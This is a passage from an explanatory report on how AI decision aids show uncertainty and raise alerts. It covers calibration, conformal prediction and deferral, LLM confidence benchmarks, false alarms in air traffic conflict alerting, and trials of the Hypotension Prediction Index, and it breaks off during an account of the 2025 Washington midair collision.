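Developers can also train several networks on the same task and measure how much their answers disagree, or do the same with one network run many times with random parts of it switched off. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of pill-recognition software that makes 50 predictions for each photograph this way. The software is more confident when nearly all 50 name the same pill than when they split three ways. However, networks that learned from the same examples can all agree on a wrong answer.

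Users can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any commercial product because it doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers. However, the model generates the stated number as text, like the rest of its answer, and the number may have little to do with the model's accuracy.

### Noisy cases and unfamiliar cases

Low confidence can mean that a case is noisy or that it is unfamiliar. In a noisy case, the assistant has learned from many similar examples, but the available data fit more than one answer. For instance, two ducts may look alike from the camera's current angle. In an unfamiliar case, the assistant has not learned from any similar examples, perhaps because an earlier operation left scars that appear in none of its training images. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

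The assistant is outside its competence when a case is unfamiliar, not when it is merely noisy. In a noisy case, "60%" may be an excellent estimate, and the surgeon can improve on it by moving the camera. In an unfamiliar case, the estimate is unreliable whether it is 60% or 95%. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that identifies enemy vehicles and is shown one with a new camouflage pattern. An explanation of the software's answer could mislead the analyst, because the features it uses have no clear meaning for such a vehicle.

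Most clinical systems combine uncertainty from gaps in the software's training and uncertainty from medically difficult cases into one score, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. A doctor may then mistake a gap in training for a difficult case and order tests when she should ignore the software.

Some common ways of estimating uncertainty work poorly on unfamiliar cases. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, trained software on retinal scans and then tested it on scans of diseases that were not in its training data. They measured how often a random unfamiliar scan received a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the software spreads its scores over the labels, scored 39%, which means the software tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar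 diseases. Disagreement between several networks scored 50%. Their own method, which checks how well another network can rebuild the scan from the features the software used, scored 98%.

On blood cells, however, entropy scored 88% and disagreement 94% for unfamiliar types, almost as good as the new method's 95%. So a hospital can't assume a method that works on one kind of image will work on another.

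### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose a controller's assistant makes 200 recommendations at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right. Its accuracy is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. To measure the error over all levels of confidence, researchers sort the recommendations into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

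expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |average confidence − share correct|

If the same assistant also makes 100 recommendations with 60% confidence and 60 are right, that group has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error is (200 ÷ 300) × 0.15 + (100 ÷ 300) × 0 = 0.10. The result depends partly on how the researchers divide the recommendations into groups.

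Developers can often reduce the error by checking the assistant on cases it did not train on, then displaying 75% where it used to display 90%. But an assistant that displayed 75% beside all 200 recommendations would be perfectly calibrated and still would not help the controller find the 50 bad ones. She also needs it to display higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Showing 90% for all 200 recommendations would score 0.21, and showing 75% would score 0.19. An assistant that gave 95% to the 150 right ones and 20% to the 50 wrong ones would score 0.01.

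### Do language models know how sure to be?

Some language models give informative confidence estimates on exam-style questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option questions and had them state their confidence. Someone who guessed every answer and said "25%" would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing would.

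Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as one of the two best, had the worst score, 0.367. A hospital that switched to a cheaper version of the same product could therefore get much worse confidence figures without any change to the display.

Calibration was worse in an August 2026 test on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved mathematical problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. Its average confidence was 61.7% on the 87 that were valid and still open, but it solved nine of them, or 10.3%. Its expected calibration error was 0.513.

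The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% confidence or more, and only 5 of the other 70. Some of the overconfidence probably arose because the model chose problems that looked solvable, which would include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. A controller's assistant does not choose its traffic, so it would not be overconfident for that reason. Even so, a developer who has found a model's confidence accurate on routine cases should not assume that it will be accurate on hard ones.

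Overconfidence is a particular worry with small models run on local computers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. These models may still contain information about their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but that their stated confidence follows a different, almost unrelated signal. Developers with access to a model's internals can use the accuracy signal to correct the stated figure. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually has no such access, so it would have to check the stated figures against its own cases.

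### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose developers want a tissue-labelling assistant's sets to include the correct label 90% of the time, and have 99 labelled images that it was not trained on. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the score that the assistant gave the correct label, so a high result means that the correct label scored low. They sort the 99 results and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If the cut-off is 0.8, the assistant will list every label with a score of at least 0.2. When it scores a new structure 0.55 for the main bile duct, 0.35 for the gallbladder's duct and 0.10 for an artery, it lists both ducts, so the surgeon knows not to clip yet.

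The guarantee holds for any model, though one with bad scores produces longer lists. The new cases must come from the same mix as the 99, so the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar cases. The 90% is an average over all cases, but Hullman and colleagues note that people often misread it as applying to the case in front of them. If 80 of every 100 patients have clean tissue and the lists contain the right answer for 95% of them, the lists could contain it for only 70% of the 20 inflamed patients and still average 90%.

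A stricter guarantee can require more data than is available. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe clinical errors in three imaging tasks. It could certify a limit of 5% in two of them but a limit of 1% in none, because there were too few severe cases to certify 1% even if the system had made no errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 severe cases in a row without an error. For a limit of 1%, the number rises to 299, and checking several claims at once requires more cases still.

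A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so the user has to find a way to choose. It may not match the possibilities an expert would consider. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets matched the experts' own sets of labels only about a third of the time.

### What each display asks of the user

| Form | Example (constructed) | What the user has to do |
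|---|---|---|
| Number | "75%" beside a proposed turn | Decide whether a 25% chance of error is acceptable here |
| Band | "Passing distance 4–8 miles" | Compare the range with the 5-mile minimum |
| Colour | Amber outline around a duct | Remember how much confidence amber stands for |
| Wording | "Probably the main bile duct" | Guess what the designers meant by "probably" |
| Set of options | "Main bile duct or gallbladder duct" | Find evidence that separates the two |
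| Withheld advice | "No recommendation for this flight" | Do the task unaided, without assuming that all is well |

A band showing the range of possible values takes a controller the least effort to use, because she already knows the limit to compare it with. It suits quantities such as distance and time, but not labels such as "bile duct", which have no range. Colour is quick to see and can mark uncertain parts of a surgical image, but it can show only a few levels of certainty.

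Words are the weakest way to show confidence, on present evidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people warier of an AI's right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer answers without making more accurate decisions. Numbers have a more selective effect. In another experiment the paper describes, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but this helps only if the numbers are calibrated. People also reason badly with probabilities, and Tomsett and colleagues cite evidence that counts are easier to use. "Right in 15 of 20 similar cases" may work better than "75%", if there is room for it.

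### Pilots in icing conditions

In the most encouraging experiment, McGuirl and Sarter (2006, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make things worse. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

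Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Pilots could feel whether the aircraft was recovering, and the reversals suggest that a display of low confidence gave them a reason to trust that feeling over the system's advice. The result may not apply to people who get no immediate feedback, such as a physician who sees a drug's effect two days after prescribing it.

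### Pharmacists checking pills

Lester and colleagues tested a confidence display on 30 US pharmacists, who compared photographs of dispensed pills with a reference picture and accepted or rejected each prescription. Each pharmacist did 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only ticks for features that matched, such as colour and shape, and the other half also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities. The AI gave wrong advice in 18 of the 100 checks done with it, far more than it normally would.

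| AI's advice | Prescription | Checks per pharmacist | Correct with ticks only | Correct with histogram | Correct without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correctly filled | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Reject | Misfilled | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Reject | Correctly filled | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| Accept | Misfilled | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from the most dangerous error, advice to accept a misfilled prescription. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions. The difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions, which is far too few to support the conclusion.

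The other rows are based on more data. When the AI advised rejection, the histogram helped pharmacists separate good advice from bad. When the AI advised acceptance, the histogram mainly made them more suspicious, and they rejected about one correctly filled prescription in 17 instead of one in 120. Most prescriptions were correctly filled, so these extra rejections made the histogram group slightly less accurate overall (93.1% against 94.2%).

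An average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so the same increase in needless rejections would mean roughly 60 more double-checks a week. The number would probably be lower, since a more accurate AI would show fewer doubtful histograms. Sixty double-checks might still be worth doing to catch one dangerous error, but we can't tell from the trial how many errors they would catch.

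Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per check. They were about seven years younger on average, which may have contributed. A companion paper, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, found that showing uncertainty increased trust in the AI. A confidence display added to make users more sceptical may therefore make them trust the AI more.

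### Passing the case to a person

One radiologist complained in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." The remedy is deferral, in which the assistant withholds its advice when its confidence is below a threshold and a person decides alone.

The threshold should depend on how much harm errors do. Suppose that following wrong advice does 20 units of harm, and that deferring to the controller does 2, counting her time and her own occasional mistakes. If the assistant's chance of being right is *p*, following its advice does (1 − *p*) × 20 units of harm on average. That is less than 2 when *p* is above 0.9, so the threshold is 90%. If she catches some of the bad advice, the threshold can be lower.

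This calculation works only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated. The assistant that showed 90% confidence but was right 75% of the time would lose 5 units per recommendation, so it should have deferred. Developers also have to check how many cases fall below the threshold, because an assistant that defers on half the traffic in a busy hour gives less help when the controller needs it most. A confidence threshold will also miss unfamiliar cases in which the software is confident, so deferral needs a separate test for unfamiliarity. Choosing whether to defer is hardest when the person and the AI are about equally good, which Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) call the zone of uncertainty in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*.

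Simulations of deferral usually assume that people who get no advice decide as they would have without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians, who treated patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and the AI scored each condition separately. Some clinicians saw all the scores, while the others saw "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful ones.

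On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its scores and 55% when it deferred. Deferral brought unnecessary treatment back to about 40%, its level without AI. But clinicians then failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI and 41% when they saw the wrong scores.

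Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that a missing score did not mean this. The visible scores may also have drawn their attention away from conditions without one. Tiredness could also have contributed, because clinicians always did the cases without AI first, but it would not obviously increase missed treatments while leaving unnecessary ones unchanged.

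Deferral would probably work less well in real use, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses and could withhold every wrong score, including the confident ones that a threshold would let through. But users may improve with practice. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among the rest, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

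On a controller's screen, a deferred case therefore needs its own mark, just as an aircraft with missing data does.

### Showing uncertainty does not cure over-reliance

A confidence display cannot help when the assistant is confidently wrong, and even a perfectly calibrated assistant sometimes is. Suppose an assistant makes 900 recommendations at 99% confidence and 100 at 60%, and is right exactly that often. It makes 49 errors. Forty are among the 60% recommendations, where the low confidence gives the user a reason to check, but the other nine are shown at 99%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain.

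Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts a blood-cell classifier's predictions with uncertainty scores. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the result is evidence that a low score reassures people when it should not. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that scores alone are not enough, because nobody judged the same cells without scores. Explaining the scores did not reliably help with the low-uncertainty errors. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong prediction because the uncertainty the software reported matched their own doubts.

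The display can also create work that the user can't complete. A surgeon who sees "60%" can look at the duct from another angle, but a user without a better source of information has no way to check. The same medical review reports that when an AI was unsure, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, who presumably had less knowledge to draw on. Busy experts may not want the extra work either, and the professional pilots in *Resilience Through Appropriation* did not.

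A more useful message would name the cause of the uncertainty and the step that would reduce it. *CURE-AI* gives the example of an assistant that flags possible high blood sugar but is missing 12 hours of readings from the patient's glucose monitor. The assistant pauses its treatment advice and asks the clinician to sync the monitor before giving insulin. Wang and colleagues' software traced much of its uncertainty about one possible lung cancer to the entry "Smoker: yes", and an oncologist saw at once that she needed to know how much the patient smoked.

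## Deciding when an alert is worth raising

An alert takes a controller's attention away from whatever she is doing, whereas she can glance at a confidence figure when she has time. Designers therefore have to decide how likely a hazard must be before the assistant interrupts her.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard account of how people and machines tell signals from noise. For a conflict detector, it distinguishes four outcomes. When two aircraft are heading for a loss of separation, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When they are not, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

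Suppose the detector gives each pair of aircraft a danger score and alerts when the score passes a threshold. Dangerous pairs usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. A lower threshold catches more dangerous pairs but raises more false alarms. To reduce misses and false alarms together, developers have to improve the detector's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell the two groups apart. Giving the detector each flight's planned turns might do this.

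The detector could also wait for better evidence, but the controller would then have less time to act. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) gives the example of two aircraft flying towards the same point, one of which is due to turn in 12 seconds. A detector that doesn't know about the turn raises a false alarm that a short wait would have avoided. But a controller, a pilot and an aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond, so the detector can't wait long. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation in which the detector looked 30 or 35 seconds ahead instead of 40.

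### How likely must a hazard be?

As with deferral, the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability of a hazard, C_false the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of a miss. Alerting costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and staying silent costs *p* × C_miss. The alert is worth raising when silence would cost more:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

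Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a conflict is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should alert the controller when the probability of a conflict is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. It should therefore raise an alert for a conflict that has a 1% chance of happening.

This rule assumes that the detector's probabilities are calibrated and that an alert always prevents the harm. If alerts prevented it only half the time, the threshold would double to about 1%. The rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same damage. The fiftieth false alarm of a shift could do far more damage than the first if it leads the controller to ignore a true alert later.

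### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

Suppose that one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is heading for a loss of separation. The detector catches 95% of these pairs and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. In 100,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (100 pairs) | 95 hits | 5 misses |
| No hazard (99,900 pairs) | 1,998 false alarms | 97,902 correct rejections |

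Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5%, are true. The detector classifies about 98% of all pairs correctly, but harmless pairs are so common that a 2% false alarm rate produces 21 false alarms for every true alert. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise the share of true alerts to nearly half, while catching every hazard would raise it only to 4.8%.

By the cost rule, this detector is still well worth having. If we count a false alarm as 1 unit and a miss as 200, then 100 unnoticed hazards would total 20,000 units without the detector. With it, the five misses and 1,998 false alarms would total about 3,000. But this calculation depends on the controller taking the 2,093rd alert as seriously as the first.

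### The FAA's study of unnecessary alerts

In early 2006, two aircraft collided in US airspace and another narrowly missed an antenna. In both cases, controllers seemed to have missed an alert or failed to respond to it properly, and FAA managers asked for a study. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings, which sound when an aircraft is getting too close to the ground or an obstacle. They used voice recordings from 22 facilities to find out whether and when controllers had responded.

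Controllers made no recorded response to 62% of the en-route conflict alerts and 44% of those around airports. For altitude warnings, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of the alerts ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting separation fall below the minimum. Of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67% received it before the alert sounded.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate from these results that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. They appear to have added the alerts that got no response to those that came too late to be useful. En route, 62% of alerts got no response and 67% of the remaining 38% came too late, which makes about 87% in total. The same calculation for alerts around airports gives 81%.

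This probably overstates the problem. A controller may have looked at two aircraft because of the alert, decided they would pass safely, and said nothing on the radio. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what controllers were aware of. The 67% is also a share of aircraft, not of alerts, and combines en-route and airport traffic. Even so, 31% of en-route conflict alerts lasted no more than 12 seconds, too short for any response to have ended them.

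The findings suggest correcting the cost rule to use the probability of a hazard that the controller has not already dealt with. If the chance of a conflict is 1% but controllers have already acted in two cases out of three, the relevant probability is about 0.3%, which is below the threshold. A detector could estimate this probability better if it had data on the clearances the controller had just given.

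### Do false alarms make controllers ignore true alerts?

Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded that the FAA should make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because research in other fields shows that people respond badly to real alerts when most alerts are useless. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this "cry wolf" effect among controllers and did not find it.

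Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts from five en-route centres and found that 45% were false, with rates at individual centres from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software did not need substantial changes.

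The 45% and the FAA's 81% to 87% are compatible because the studies counted different things. Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks to judge whether a loss of separation was really coming, while Allendoerfer and colleagues asked whether the controller needed the alert. If a controller has just told a pilot to climb out of a conflict, an alert that sounds before the climb begins could be true by the radar tracks and still be unnecessary.

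The studies also measured responses differently. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same research, counted a response only if an aircraft changed its path. In the FAA's recordings, most responses were traffic advisories, which tell a pilot about a nearby aircraft. Only about a third of the aircraft that received a response were told to change course, height or speed. Radar tracks would not show many of these advisories.

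Wickens and colleagues provide the better evidence on crying wolf, because they tested for it directly while the FAA study inferred it from other fields. But even at the centre with the lowest false alarm rate, 28% of alerts were false, so they could not compare controllers with colleagues who rarely heard a false alarm. Their sample of a few hundred alerts was also unlikely to include a rare disaster. US accident investigators had found 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it appropriately. False alarms may not have been to blame, since controllers can also miss an alert because it is too quiet.

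Together, the studies support removing alerts that are useless for a known reason, but not raising the threshold for every alert. In the FAA's sample, 52% of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts were special cases, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights whose paths had been agreed beforehand. Software that recognised these flights could raise fewer nuisance alerts without missing more conflicts among ordinary traffic.

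### An aircraft in conflict with itself

A system in West Africa had a much higher rate of false alarms. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three controllers reviewed all 315 conflict alerts recorded in one area of upper airspace between January and November 2023 and judged 313 of them false. That is 99.4%, although the paper gives the rate as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others.

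Most of the alerts had a simple technical cause. The system tracked aircraft both by radar and by the positions they broadcast. In 229 cases it failed to match the two and treated one aircraft as two in the same place. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft, only false positions. The remaining 57 involved two real aircraft, but in 55 of these the aircraft had enough separation.

The reviewers counted an alert as true only if the aircraft were actually closer than the minimum, so an alert that helped a controller prevent a loss of separation would count as false. This could affect only the 55 pairs, so at least 258 of the 315 alerts (82%) were false by any reasonable definition.

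Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload, and seven said they inhibited the alerts. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that they ignored true alerts, of which there were only two. Controllers also had other, more accurate tools that showed conflicts earlier. The 315 alerts came to less than one a day for the whole airspace, so it seems people can lose faith in even a rare alert if it is almost never right. Diack and colleagues recommend matching the two sources of position data properly, which would remove most of the false alerts without raising the threshold.

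### Compliance and reliance on silence

Controllers who inhibit alerts show low compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds. People also need to rely on an alerting system's silence, so that they can do other work when no alert has sounded. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance on silence.

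The threshold therefore affects the controller's other work as well as her response to alerts. With a low threshold, she may be slow to check each alert, but she can safely stop searching for conflicts herself until the next one. A high threshold gives her good reason to act on an alert, but she must keep searching for conflicts the detector missed.

Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off with student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass too close. In one experiment, the warning system produced as many misses as false alarms. In another, a lower threshold produced four false alarms for every miss. The system was 75% accurate in both. With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the warnings, but they steered better and identified conflicts more accurately.

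This supports a low threshold, but the conditions were much more favorable than in air traffic control. More than half of the aircraft were involved in real conflicts, so 42 of 58 alerts were true even with the lower threshold. The result may not hold when 95% of alerts are false.

A system's reliability is also different from the share of its alerts that are useful. Wickens and Colcombe measure reliability as the share of all events that the system classifies correctly, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The imaginary detector in the table was 98% reliable in this sense, although only 4.5% of its alerts were true. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 2005 research by Wickens and Stephen Dixon suggesting that people do better without automation that is less than 70% reliable (Wickens and Colcombe cite a similar limit of about 75%). They argue that conflict alerts fall far short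 because more than 80% are unnecessary. But applying the 70% limit to the share of useful alerts would rule out almost any detector of rare hazards.

### Graded alerts and temporary suppression

Designers can also make false alarms less disruptive by grading alerts, so that they become more noticeable as the hazard becomes more urgent or more likely. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest three levels based on the time left before a loss of separation. The first is a small mark beside the aircraft, and the strongest signal is used only when the loss is imminent.

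A likelihood alert is graded by probability instead. For example, its software might have data showing that similar situations led to a loss of separation 5% of the time. The cost rule supports this grading. A faint mark distracts the controller only slightly when it is false, so even a small probability justifies it, while an alarm that interrupts the controller mid-sentence needs a higher probability. Urgency matters too, because a 5% chance of trouble in 30 seconds needs attention sooner than the same chance in five minutes.

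The evidence for grading alerts is weaker than the argument for it. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, three alert levels were no better than two overall. In the first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them when it was hard. It sounded only for aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles, and 3 miles or less counted as a conflict. Pilots could therefore tell from it that a case was borderline, but not whether it was a conflict, which may be why it was least useful when they were busy.

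Another option is to let controllers suppress an alert temporarily. A controller who has checked a pair of aircraft doesn't need a flashing warning about them, but if she switches it off completely, she may get no warning when the situation gets worse. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend something like a snooze button. The alert might return if the conflict still existed 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss of separation was 45 seconds away instead of 75. Controllers could not suppress an alert that already met the stricter limit.

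Snoozing would suit conflicts that a controller is already resolving. It would not help much with alerts that last only a few seconds, because snoozing them takes longer than waiting for them to stop. The display would need to mark snoozed alerts so that a controller taking over the sector can see them.

### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Operating rooms also have many useless alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which alarms sounded as often as every four and a half minutes and up to 75% of them were false or uninformative. In another study they cite, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms. A warning before the patient's condition worsens could be more useful. The best-studied example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences.

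Hypotension is low blood pressure. The index uses machine learning to analyse the pressure wave that each heartbeat sends through an artery, and gives a score from 0 to 100. A high score predicts that the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over the whole heartbeat, will fall below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. The alarm threshold is usually 85. The index is meant to give up to 15 minutes' warning, so that anaesthetists can give fluids or drugs before the pressure falls.

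The index shows how much the base rate matters. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested it in intensive care, where about 30% of the cases ended in hypotension. At a threshold of 85, the index detected 92% of these cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of the rest. That false alarm rate is more than eight times the imaginary conflict detector's, but 64% of the alerts were true because hypotension was so common. Raising the threshold to 90 increased the share of true alerts to 69% and lowered the detection rate only to 91%, though warnings came later.

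Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with kidney and heart injury, so preventing it might protect patients. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients whose anaesthetists used the index and 7.0% of those who received standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with effects ranging from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. Complications, deaths and time in hospital did not differ significantly either.

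The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or whether anaesthetists followed the treatment plan. We therefore can't tell whether the alerts failed to prevent low pressure or whether preventing it failed to protect the kidneys.

Smaller trials suggest that the alerts do reduce low blood pressure. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. In the seven that measured pressure, patients treated with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg. Kidney injury, complications and deaths again did not improve significantly. A lung-surgery trial described in *Year in Review 2025* also found less hypotension with the index but no improvement in kidney injury, which occurred in five of 75 patients with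 the index and three of 71 without it.

The blood pressure results are less certain than they look because anaesthetists knew which patients had the index and may have watched them more closely. Earlier treatment can also raise blood pressure too much. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial of 99 patients, reports less hypotension with the index but also more high blood pressure and greater use of a drug that raises it.

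### Would a plain pressure alarm do as well?

Critics argue that the index mostly repeats the current blood pressure, which is already on the monitor. According to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, the index's developers used information about the outcome when they selected the training data, so the model mainly learned that patients with lower pressure now are more likely to have hypotension soon. For example, if developers left out patients whose pressure was fairly low but then recovered, the model would have few examples for learning the difference between a harmless dip and the start of a fall. The same review cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the current pressure had a correlation of 0.99.

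An index of 85 corresponds to a mean pressure of about 72 to 76 mmHg, according to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*. The trials may therefore have compared treatment that began when pressure was in the low 70s with treatment aimed at keeping it above 65. Starting earlier would reduce hypotension even if the software added nothing. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* describes a 2024 study by Mulder in which the index and a plain pressure alarm predicted hypotension five minutes ahead almost equally well.

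In some patients the index gives little advance warning of low blood pressure. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* studied intensive-care patients receiving kidney support. The index raised a median of 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false. When an alarm was true, the patient's pressure averaged 63.4 mmHg, already below the limit. These patients were sicker than most people having planned surgery, so the alarm rate may not apply to the operating room.

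The monitor that displays the index also measures how the heart and blood vessels are working, which can help an anaesthetist choose between fluids and drugs. A hospital could combine those measurements with a plain pressure alarm, so they are not a reason to prefer the index as the trigger.

A fair test would give both groups an early alarm and vary only what triggers it. In early 2026, Mulder, Florax and colleagues published a plan for such a trial, *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*. It assigns 142 patients either to an alarm that sounds when the index exceeds 85 or to one that sounds when mean arterial pressure drops below 72 mmHg. Part of the monitor is covered so that clinicians do not know which alarm they are hearing. The trial's main measure is the amount of hypotension, and 142 patients are too few to show whether either alarm prevents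 kidney injury.

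## Getting an alert noticed by someone who is busy

Even a justified alert achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. The person must notice that something has changed, identify which alert it is and what it refers to, understand what will happen if nobody intervenes, decide what to do, and do it. If a controller got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 77% of alerts would lead to the right action.

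Li and Li's *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* distinguishes three ways in which controllers fail to detect a visual warning: they may not see it, they may look straight at it without taking it in, or they may misinterpret it. A brighter warning could help a controller who hasn't seen it, but not one who has misinterpreted it.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The tower's conflict alert, a conventional system without AI, worked. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the alert began about 26 seconds before the collision. It consisted of a sound, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list of conflicts.

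One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the airliner. They replied that they had it in sight, and he approved their request for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye. *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that he then became busy, with twelve aircraft on his frequencies 90 seconds before the collision and 29 transmissions between him and the pilots in the last two minutes, about one every four seconds.

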